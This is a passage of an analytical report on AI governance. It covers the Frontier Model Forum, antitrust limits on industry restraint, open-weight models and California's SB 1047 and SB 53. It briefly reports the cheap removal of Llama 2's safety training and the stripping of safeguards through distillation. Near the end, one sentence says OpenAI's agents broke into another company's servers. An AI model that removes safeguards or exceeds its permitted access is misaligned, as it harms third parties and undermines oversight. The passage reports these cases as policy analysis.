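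The members also set the agenda. In 2023 the founders promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives". The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* describes governance by an executive director and a board of company representatives, and does not mention advisers. At least four of the six board members listed in the annual report work in policy or public affairs. None of the Forum's publications is about job losses or discrimination, and none proposes that companies develop AI more slowly.

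Fligstein and McAdam expect governance units to collect and standardise the information that everyone relies on. The Forum did this in a March 2025 brief that sorts the results of biological safety tests into those companies should publish, those they should share only with trusted experts, and those they should keep private. There are good reasons not to publish instructions for making a virus, but the brief also reflects the companies' own view of how much outsiders should learn about them.

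By mid-2026 the Forum had announced no sanctions against any member, and its membership criteria contain no procedure for expelling one. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised four companies for retreating from their promises to pause, but all four stayed in the Forum. They hadn't clearly broken its rules, which require only a process that could delay a release.

It is harder to tell whether the Forum has shaped any laws. It had sent five formal comments to American government bodies by March 2026, and NIST hosts a Forum presentation on reporting incidents, but this is evidence of access rather than influence. Lawmakers who wanted to copy safety frameworks didn't need the Forum, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Forum issued its first brief on what a framework should contain. The Forum may matter more from now on, because California's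 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and the Forum is the obvious place to form such a consensus.

The best evidence for Fligstein and McAdam's prediction concerns distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In April 2026, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors who distilled their models in breach of their terms of service. The Forum had published a brief on distillation in February, on the same day that Anthropic published its own account of such attacks. Meserole (2026) argued in *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a congressional subcommittee, that distillation copies a model's abilities but not its safeguards. The loss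 of safeguards is a real danger, especially if the copy is an open-weight model, but stopping distillation also protects the Forum's members from cheaper rivals.

Some of the Forum's work is inconvenient for its members, which suggests that the Forum does more than reassure the public. Its safety fund helped pay for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, on which OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of the expert virologists who took it.

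### The case for a shared channel

A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so a company that finds one and doesn't share it leaves its rivals' users exposed. Companies may still hesitate to tell each other, because competitors who exchange confidential information can get into legal trouble. In a brief on information sharing, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) therefore calls for clearer legal protections. The brief covers both voluntary sharing and incident reporting, in which a company reports to an authority, usually after someone has been hurt. A legal duty to report incidents would not replace voluntary sharing, which can happen before anyone is hurt.

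Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what competitors may share under antitrust and export control law. He said he would not lobby for specific measures, and the Forum has a policy against lobbying. But he also advised lawmakers to strengthen existing channels rather than create entirely new ones, which favours the Forum, the channel he runs.

The Forum's defenders can also argue that practice has to come before regulation, since a government can't require a test that nobody has invented. This is a good reason to let companies develop tests, but a weaker reason to let them decide which tests are sufficient. One expert whom Confino (2023) interviewed when the Forum began said it was up to policymakers to prevent lax rules "virtually co-written" by the companies that would benefit. That is difficult for governments that depend on the same companies for much of what they know about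 the technology.

### A proposed standards authority

Three of the Forum's founders now want a second body, which suggests they don't think the Forum can do everything they need. In July 2026 Hassabis proposed an American organisation to test the most powerful models before release. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) says it could also slow the industry down if necessary. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called for a slower pace in September.

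The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft presidential order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. They decided to go ahead alone and hoped to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The new body would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Nobody had yet explained how it would enforce its standards.

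The comparison with FINRA is misleading for an industry body without government backing. American brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine them or bar them from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA and can overturn its decisions. A voluntary authority could expel an AI company but couldn't stop it from building models.

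Smaller developers worry that the new body would be too strong. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, accused the dominant laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, but asked who would write them and whose interests they would protect. If customers or governments began to demand the body's certificate, an expensive test would burden Cohere far more than Google.

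### When critics have seats

The industry had already set up a body with a broader membership. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016, and Apple joined a few months later. They invited human rights groups, universities and other nonprofits to join, and gave people from outside the companies half the seats on the board. The Partnership covered subjects that the Forum leaves out, such as fairness and the effects of AI on work.

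The digital rights group Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. It said it had not seen the Partnership change its member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance, which the Partnership was unlikely to endorse because some of its members sold the technology. Baidu, the first Chinese member, had left a few months earlier, citing financial reasons.

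After these departures, the Partnership went on to publish guidance on subjects such as AI-generated media and the safe release of large models. But Access Now's complaint suggests that giving challengers seats does little if the organisation can't bind its most powerful members. The civil society groups could argue or leave, and leaving did the companies little harm beyond some bad publicity.

Google and Microsoft had seven years' experience of working with critics when they helped found the Frontier Model Forum without them. Confidentiality was a respectable reason to leave critics out, since companies can't discuss how to defeat their own safeguards in a large, open group. But it doesn't explain why the promised advisory board is missing from the Forum's later account of its governance.

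### Impact statements at NeurIPS

The most important governance units within machine learning research are its conferences. Unlike the Forum, a conference can punish researchers by rejecting their papers, which can hold back their careers.

In 2018 a group of computer scientists led by Brent Hecht proposed that peer reviewers should require authors to discuss the likely harms of their work as well as its benefits. NeurIPS adopted a mild version in 2020, requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, both good and bad. The organisers promised not to reject a paper solely because of its statement, and researchers doing theoretical work could write that they foresaw no consequences. Reviewers could also refer papers that raised serious ethical concerns to specialists.

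In 2021, the conference replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that covered reproducibility, consent, the pay of people who label data, and possible negative effects on society. Authors could answer "no" to a question and explain why.

This change was partly a retreat, because authors no longer had to write about consequences. But many of the 2020 statements were vague, and a specialist in optimisation theory may have nothing useful to say about society. The checklist also asked specifically about harm, so authors couldn't write only about benefits. Ethics reviewers continued to examine the papers that worried other reviewers.

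Fligstein and McAdam's prediction fits NeurIPS only in part. The organisers took up a critic's idea and greatly weakened it, which looks like absorption. But the requirement applied to famous laboratories and unknown students alike, and there is little sign that it helped incumbents. A larger weakness is that a conference governs only papers, so a company that doesn't want to discuss a model's consequences can release it without submitting anything.

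### Why slowing down together may be illegal

American antitrust law limits what bodies like the Forum can do. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements to limit output. A promise among AI companies to delay better models would look much like such an agreement.

Good intentions may not protect competitors who agree to limit competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers used to forbid its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that competitors can't justify such a ban by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

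Courts treat technical standards more leniently because standards usually help buyers, but incumbents can abuse them too. In 1980 American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, recruited 230 people to vote at the annual meeting of a fire safety association. They blocked a proposal to approve plastic conduit, 394 votes to 390. A plastic conduit maker sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to give the steel companies immunity. Gomez fears that incumbents could abuse standards in a similar way.

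Sharing information about security threats is much safer legally. American antitrust authorities told companies in 2014 that well-designed sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The law therefore helps to explain why the Forum shares jailbreaks but doesn't discipline its members or set a pace for them. Fligstein and McAdam expect governance units to be gentle with incumbents, and here the state also discourages them from being stricter.

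On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown. The subscribers will have to show more than several executives expressing the same opinion, because American courts don't treat parallel behaviour alone as proof of an agreement. Three of the four companies were planning a standards body together at the time, which may help the subscribers' case.

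Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. An exemption written for safety could also protect an ordinary cartel. Guidance from regulators, which Meserole had requested, carries less of that risk, but it only describes how the authorities intend to enforce the law, so private plaintiffs like the subscribers could still sue.

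A government could avoid the problem by imposing the limit itself, because companies that obey a law have not made an agreement with each other. Competitors may also lawfully lobby together for such a law.

### Restraint without an agreement

Companies might slow down without any agreement if each found it profitable. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses game theory to work out when that would happen.

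In their model, each of two firms chooses a speed between 0, which means pausing, and 1, which means racing. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. Safety, which includes alignment research and society's preparedness, advances at a constant rate g, between 0 and 1, that the firms can't change. What matters is the distance D between the more capable firm and the safety level. There is no risk while D is zero or less. Above that, a disaster can strike at any moment, and the risk stays the same or rises as D grows. A disaster ends both firms' profits for ever. Until then, firm 1 earns profits at the rate

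exp(αA₁ − βA₂)

where A₁ and A₂ are the two firms' capabilities and α is greater than β. Each firm gains from its own progress and loses a smaller amount from its rival's, so both earn more when they advance together.

The simplest case has a constant risk λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. Suppose the firms start level with each other and with safety, and discount future profits at the rate r. The value to each firm, as a multiple of its current annual profit, is then:

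- If both race: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)
- If both keep pace with safety: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

Keeping pace is worth more than racing when the yearly risk, λ, exceeds (1 − g)(α − β). If racing together raises both firms' profits by about 10 per cent a year and safety advances half as fast as racing firms do, the threshold is about 5 per cent a year. If safety advances nine-tenths as fast, the threshold falls to 1 per cent.

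Firms may still race above that threshold. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, in which neither firm can gain by changing only its own strategy. Racing is the equilibrium when the risk is low, and pacing is when the risk is high. In between, both are possible, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. If a firm is level with a rival who will race regardless, pausing would lose it money without reducing the danger, because the rival's model will still move ahead of safety. But a firm with a clear lead can reduce the danger by stopping.

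A pause also takes time to work. If the leader's models are six months of full-speed development ahead of safety work, and safety work advances at half that speed, it needs a year to catch up. The risk continues during that year because the model that creates it already exists.

Some of the model's assumptions work against restraint and others favor it. The firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if the firms also cared about everyone else. But the two firms agree on how large the risk is, unlike real executives, and no third company can overtake them. A determined third racer would weaken the case for restraint, since two firms that paused would no longer control the frontier. The model also treats safety progress as independent of what the companies do, although they employ many of the people who produce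 it.

Its most useful result is that pacing is harder to sustain when a firm can hide new capabilities until release, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The Forum's agreement already covers some dangerous capabilities, but detailed exchanges about unreleased products could look like collusion. An independent evaluator with access to every company's internal models could publish the same information without the companies talking to each other.

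## Accelerationists and the defence of open models

Many people who oppose AI safety proposals hold one or both of two views that are easy to confuse. Accelerationists believe that faster technological progress is good in itself. Defenders of open models believe that restricting access to the technology would concentrate power in a few companies and harm science and security. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen holds both views. But Yann LeCun, who wants companies to publish their models, doubts that language models will lead to human-level intelligence. And an accelerationist can support a laboratory that keeps its work secret, as long as it makes fast progress.

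### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces it to a post in May 2022 by a pseudonymous user called Beff Jezos. Forbes later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google.

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* bases the movement's argument on physics. According to the physicist Jeremy England, matter tends to rearrange itself in ways that capture and disperse energy. Life does this well, and intelligence helps life do it better. Companies and states compete for resources much as organisms do, so capitalism is a kind of intelligence that directs resources to whatever helps civilisation grow. Regulators can't steer such a complicated system, and their rules suppress the variety it needs to adapt. The movement concludes that people should speed the process up and follow the "will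 of the universe".

The claim about variety relies on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which states that a population's average fitness rises in proportion to the variance in its fitness. Suppose half of an economy grows by 10 per cent a year and the other half doesn't grow at all. Average growth is 5 per cent at first, but after a year the faster half makes up more of the economy, so average growth rises to about 5.24 per cent. If both halves grew by 5 per cent, the average would stay at 5 per cent.

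This is a good argument for letting companies experiment when a failure harms only the company that fails, but it is weak when an experiment could harm everyone, as AI safety advocates fear.

The physics is also a weak guide to what people should do. A reader's comment under the post imagines a doctor who refuses to treat a cancer patient because the universe wants her body's nutrients back. Even if the universe tends towards more intelligence, that doesn't make more intelligence good, and thermodynamics doesn't determine how quickly people should pursue it.

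The deepest disagreement is about the place of humans in the future. The post declares "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", and predicts that intelligence will move to machines as it spreads to the stars. Someone who believes this may not consider the loss of human control a disaster.

### Andreessen's manifesto

Andreessen co-founded the browser company Netscape and later the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. His *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published on 16 October 2023, argues that technology is the only lasting source of growth and that free markets are the best way to develop it. He put Beff Jezos first in a list of "patron saints", but he did not adopt all of e/acc's beliefs. He wrote that machines work for people and that people will always be their masters.

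He argues on moral grounds that slowing AI down causes deaths, because AI could prevent deaths from disease, accidents and war. He calls deaths that AI would have prevented "a form of murder".

The harm done by delaying AI has to be compared with the risk that delay might reduce. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 6 million people died who could have been saved. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.075 percentage points. Andreessen therefore needs to show that the danger is negligible or that delay wouldn't reduce it, but in the manifesto he only asserts that such fears are unwarranted.

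Andreessen's list of enemies attracted the most attention. He wrote that they were bad ideas, not bad people, and that for six decades a "demoralization campaign" had been turning society against technology under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics". This put safety and ethics researchers, who had never managed to unite, on the same side. He also listed regulatory capture, monopolies and cartels, which many of his critics oppose too.

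The manifesto describes its philosophy as neither political nor utopian. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, argued that it is both. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, who also considers himself a techno-optimist, replied in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?* that optimism means working for a good future rather than declaring one inevitable.

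### Buterin's middle position

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote the most substantial reply. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he agreed that delaying technology is usually very harmful, but argued that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed. Progress on the ozone layer and solar power took more than markets. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and solar panels became cheap partly because people worried about the climate and paid for research.

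Buterin also thought AI was different from earlier technologies because it could replace humans as the most intelligent species. However, he distrusted plans that give a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hope it acts wisely. His example was the OpenAI board that had just dismissed Sam Altman.

He called his alternative "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. The idea is to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as better ventilation against airborne diseases, faster vaccines and more secure software. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, praised the essay for combining ideas that people often think conflict.

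Safety advocates objected that this might take decades, while superintelligence could be a few years away. Buterin found this the most convincing criticism, and in *d/acc* (2025) he set out what he would support if it was right. He preferred to start with legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hacks into, which would give them a reason to secure it. If that wasn't enough, he favoured a "soft pause" that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved their use every week.

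This would give three organisations enormous power, which is awkward for someone who distrusts centralised control, although they could only stop all the chips or none of them. The proposal also exempts consumer hardware, so a soft pause could stop companies from training new models, but people could still use any published model that runs on their own computers.

### Meta and the case for open weights

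An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Users can adapt it, keep their data private and continue to use it even if the developer goes bankrupt or changes its terms. Meta became the best-known American defender of such models almost by accident. In February 2023 it offered its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and within about a week someone leaked the weights online. In July Meta released Llama 2 free for most commercial uses, though companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed permission.

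LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, expected people to get most of their information through AI assistants, and thought it would be dangerous for democracy if a few companies controlled those assistants. He compared AI to the software that runs the internet, much of which is open and benefits from many people looking for flaws. He wanted governments to regulate uses of AI, not research. In October 2023 he accused Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of spreading fear to get rules that would shut out open competitors. Hassabis said he disagreed.

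That December, Meta and IBM founded the AI Alliance with more than 50 companies, universities and research bodies to promote open development. Its members included Hugging Face, Intel, Oracle, CERN and NASA. The Alliance had considerable resources behind it, as the founders said that members together spent over $80 billion a year on research and development. Unlike the Frontier Model Forum, it admitted universities and small companies.

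Meta also had a commercial reason to give its models away. It earns money from advertising, not from selling access to models, so it loses little by releasing a model for free and gains if outside programmers improve it. A free model also makes it harder for OpenAI or Google to charge high prices. These incentives don't make LeCun's arguments wrong, but they suggest that Meta would support openness only while it was useful to the company.

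### The misuse argument

A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, ban users and fix flaws. Once it publishes the weights, it can't do any of this for the copies other people have downloaded, or take those copies back. Users can also remove the model's safety training. In October 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues did this to the chat versions of Llama 2 for less than $200.

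For policy, the relevant risk is the danger that open weights add to what already exists. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, calls this the "marginal risk" in its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) and measures it against other technologies, including closed models. An open model that explains how to grow a virus adds little risk if textbooks and search engines already explain it equally well.

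Early experiments found little added risk from language models of any kind. In January 2024 the research organisation RAND reported that teams' plans for a simulated biological attack were not significantly more workable with a language model than with the internet alone. OpenAI gave similar tasks to 100 biology experts and students that month. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, and students 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, but a sample of that size could easily miss a modest effect.

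NTIA received 332 public comments and considered whether to restrict, monitor or promote open weights. It chose monitoring because the evidence didn't show that restrictions were needed, or rule out needing them later. It conceded that there might be no proof of danger until someone had already built or released a dangerous model. Waiting for evidence is therefore riskier with open weights, which can't be recalled once released, than with most products.

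Developers can look for some of this evidence before a release. Before publishing two open-weight models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a copy of the larger one to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, as an attacker might. The altered model was still less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3 and only slightly better at biology than existing open models. This is a much better test than counting refusals, although an attacker may later find better training methods.

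Marginal risk has another weakness as a standard. If each developer compares its model with the best one already available, many small increases in risk can each pass the test but add up to a large one. The evidence from 2024 is also out of date, because it predates o3's results against expert virologists and open models have improved greatly since then.

### Open models in December 2026

The best open-weight models are now Chinese. Companies elsewhere are trying to catch up. The table shows some of the results that Amazon (2026) published on 1 December with Ergo, its first large open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from the Chinese company Moonshot.

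| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Mistral Large 4 | Meta's Muse Spark Open | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (coding) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 59.1 | 56.6 | 75.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 63.3 | 46.2 | 30.1 | 5.1 | 65.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 35.7 | 21.3 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 70.2 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's own coding test) | 58.6 | 65.4 | 39.4 | 28.1 | 85.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's own) | 13.1 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 1.2 | 72.6 |

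Kimi had the best open-weight score on eight of the nine public tests. Ergo led on all three of Amazon's private tests. That is less impressive because Amazon designed them, though it kept their data out of Ergo's training. Small differences in scores aren't reliable. For example, the French company Mistral reports a score of 41 for its own model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 11 points higher than Amazon's figure for the same model.

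The government agency had recommended tracking how far open models lag behind closed ones. These results suggest the gap depends heavily on the task. Kimi slightly beats every closed model in the comparison on DeepSWE, but open models are far behind on science and very long tasks. If the most dangerous uses of AI require long, independent work, closed models may still have a useful lead, though there is little reason to expect that lead to last.

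Meta changed course twice. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it made open. LeCun left at the end of that year to start his own company. Meta kept its new Muse models closed at first, then released a version called Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) promotes it as able to run on a high-end desktop computer. Less than seven weeks later, Amazon's comparison put the model behind Ergo on 11 of 12 tests.

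Meta only partly returned to openness. Chen (2026) reports in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* that Meta gave the model extra safety training and checked it against the thresholds in its internal risk framework. Meta kept a more capable model, Muse Wonder, closed. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, cited security and performance. Meta, which had led the campaign for openness, now decides whether to release each model's weights using procedures that safety advocates helped to develop.

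Mistral was similarly cautious. *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk'* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the company opened Large 4 to the public on its own servers on 6 October but planned about three weeks of testing with developers, security specialists and government authorities before publishing the weights. Mistral says the final version refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious hacking requests, more than any other open model it tested. Those refusals protect against casual misuse, but the figure is little guide to what attackers could do if they retrained the model.

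Mistral's main argument for openness is sovereignty, meaning that governments and companies should control the AI they depend on. The argument became more persuasive in 2026, when the US government used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. A European ministry that runs Large 4 on its own computers can't lose access that way.

China's lead also weakens the case for restricting American or European open models. As long as anyone can download Kimi, banning a less capable model such as Muse Spark Open would barely reduce the danger and would push users towards Chinese models. The leading developer's open models add the most risk, and Western governments currently have little authority over that developer. A rule on open weights would achieve little without China's agreement.

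### Does safety serve incumbents?

Andreessen had made the charge of self-interest in an essay a few months before his manifesto. He borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists, in which Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons and bootleggers supported them because they could then sell illegal alcohol without competition. In Andreessen's version, sincere safety advocates are the Baptists, and executives who want rules that keep out new competitors are the bootleggers.

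The complaint has some merit. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable models, and a company with many lawyers can obtain a licence more easily. Closed developers would benefit if governments banned free alternatives to their products. Aidan Gomez of Cohere made much the same complaint about the proposed standards authority in 2026.

But the charge doesn't fit everything safety advocates have asked for. The pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in March 2023 applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, so it would have stopped OpenAI and its closest rivals while letting smaller companies catch up. Many advocates were also worried about AI long before there was an industry to protect. And a rule that benefits a dominant company can still be justified if it reduces danger enough to outweigh the loss of competition, whatever its supporters'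 motives.

The charge also applies to those who make it. Andreessen's firm led a €385 million investment in Mistral two months after the manifesto, and strict rules on open weights could have greatly reduced the value of that investment.

### Who is the challenger?

Accelerationists describe themselves as rebels against an establishment of officials, academics and worried experts. That was partly true in late 2023, when governments were holding summits on AI safety, but it has been much less true in the United States since January 2025. President Trump made Sriram Krishnan, a partner at Andreessen's firm, a White House adviser on AI, and in July 2025 the administration adopted a plan that encouraged open models. Technology investors have also spent heavily on lobbying and elections.

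In the industry that builds the most capable models, companies that publish weights are challengers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They have an alternative vision, and they are trying to make the incumbents' main product cheap. But Meta and Amazon are also incumbents in advertising and cloud computing, and they use the profits to pay for their models. Meta in 2023 therefore fits Fligstein and McAdam's idea of an invader better than their idea of a challenger.

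Amazon is even harder to classify. It publishes Ergo, has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. Among open-weight developers, the Chinese companies are the incumbents, and Amazon and Mistral are the challengers.

Alliances in these conflicts change with the issue, so a division into two sides doesn't describe them well. Some leading laboratories and safety advocates have opposed the defenders of open models over licensing. Safety advocates opposed nearly everyone in the industry over a pause, until several of its leaders came to support a slower pace in 2026. Safety advocates and defenders of open models often agree on access for outside researchers, since academics can study a model's internal workings only if they have its weights.

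Fligstein and McAdam can partly accommodate this, because they expect a field's boundaries to shift with the issue. But this means no single list of incumbents and challengers works for AI as a whole, and analysts can always choose a dispute in which a group they favour looks weak.

The split also makes a united challenge to the leading laboratories less likely. Safety advocates and defenders of open models both fear that a few companies will control AI, but one group wants strict limits on the most capable models and the other wants everyone to have them. OpenAI's founders were torn between these positions almost from the start. They promised openness in public, while Ilya Sutskever privately favoured making OpenAI more secretive later.

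## The fight over AI safety laws in the United States

Defenders of open models helped defeat a 2024 California bill that was the first serious attempt to make AI safety a legal duty in the United States. Fligstein and McAdam argue that when a field's members can't end a crisis themselves, the state often imposes the terms. American legislation since the bill's defeat is a good test of that claim. The field is government policy on AI, in which lawmakers, companies and campaign groups compete over what developers must do.

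### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered only models that both took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, probably about five times as many as GPT-4, and cost more than $100 million in computing power. Because of the cost threshold, the bill would have continued to apply only to developers with a lot of money even if computing prices fell.

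The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere did not count.

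Before training a model, a developer had to protect it from theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. If the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the developer couldn't release it or use it for anything except training and testing. Developers also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to identify their customers and find out whether those customers planned to train such a model.

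The state's attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 per cent for later violations. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could compare its safety plan with those of its competitors, so the industry's standards would have helped define the legal duty.

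### Amendments and supporters

Legislators weakened the bill several times. According to Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the original version called for developers to determine that a model did not have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. In August 2024 legislators dropped criminal penalties for false statements and limited most fines to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. They also replaced a planned regulatory division with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports.

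Anthropic had asked for several of these changes. Amodei then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Musk supported it too. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that Congress should deal with risks to national security and that the bill might drive companies out of California. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, asked Newsom to sign the bill.

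Academics were just as divided. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, while LeCun, Andrew Ng and ImageNet's creator, Fei-Fei Li, opposed it. Li argued that it would harm open models and university research by holding developers responsible for what other people did with their work. Her worry was reasonable, because the bill required developers to plan for people removing a model's safeguards, which is much harder to prevent when the weights are open.

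Investors were less divided. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator campaigned against the bill, and few prominent investors other than Musk defended it. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, said the bill would have stifled innovation.

These alliances only partly match the theory's division between incumbents and challengers. In 2024 Anthropic and Musk's xAI were much smaller than Google, so one could call their support a challenge to the incumbents. But many start-ups with far less money sided with Google.

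### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate passed it by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller models might prove as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a risky setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

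Senator Wiener's office replied that the veto left companies facing no binding restrictions from American policymakers, and that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". Mowshowitz wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly required companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. That understates the bill's strictness, because the bill also banned unreasonably dangerous releases.

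Newsom's later actions cast doubt on his main objection, that the bill ignored smaller models. Exactly a year after the 2024 veto, he signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which used the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations and applied most of its duties only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. He may have changed his mind after a group of experts he had appointed, including Li, recommended more transparency, but it probably mattered more that the new bill required much less of companies.

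### SB 53 and existing practice

The table compares the vetoed bill with the law that took effect on 1 January 2026, using the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Must show reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Developer writes its own, publishes it and must follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
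| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year | None, but developer must describe its use of outside assessors |
| Reporting incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10% of training computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Protects all employees | Protects employees responsible for assessing or managing serious risks |
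| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None; reports go to the Office of Emergency Services |

SB 53 largely wrote existing company practice into law. Legislators noted in its text that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice". But a company that breaks its own framework now also breaks the law. Large developers must also regularly give the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, which few outsiders would otherwise learn about.

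The law doesn't specify how strict a framework must be. A company can weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Even the largest fine for a single violation is trivial for a company of Anthropic's size.

SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly. Most of its categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The only other one covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this. A developer whose agents broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, might not have to report the break-in. SB 1047 would probably have required a report within three days, because it covered models that acted without a user's request in a way that increased the risk of critical harm.

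The whistleblower rules have a similar gap. They protect safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues, but they don't mention outside evaluators such as METR.

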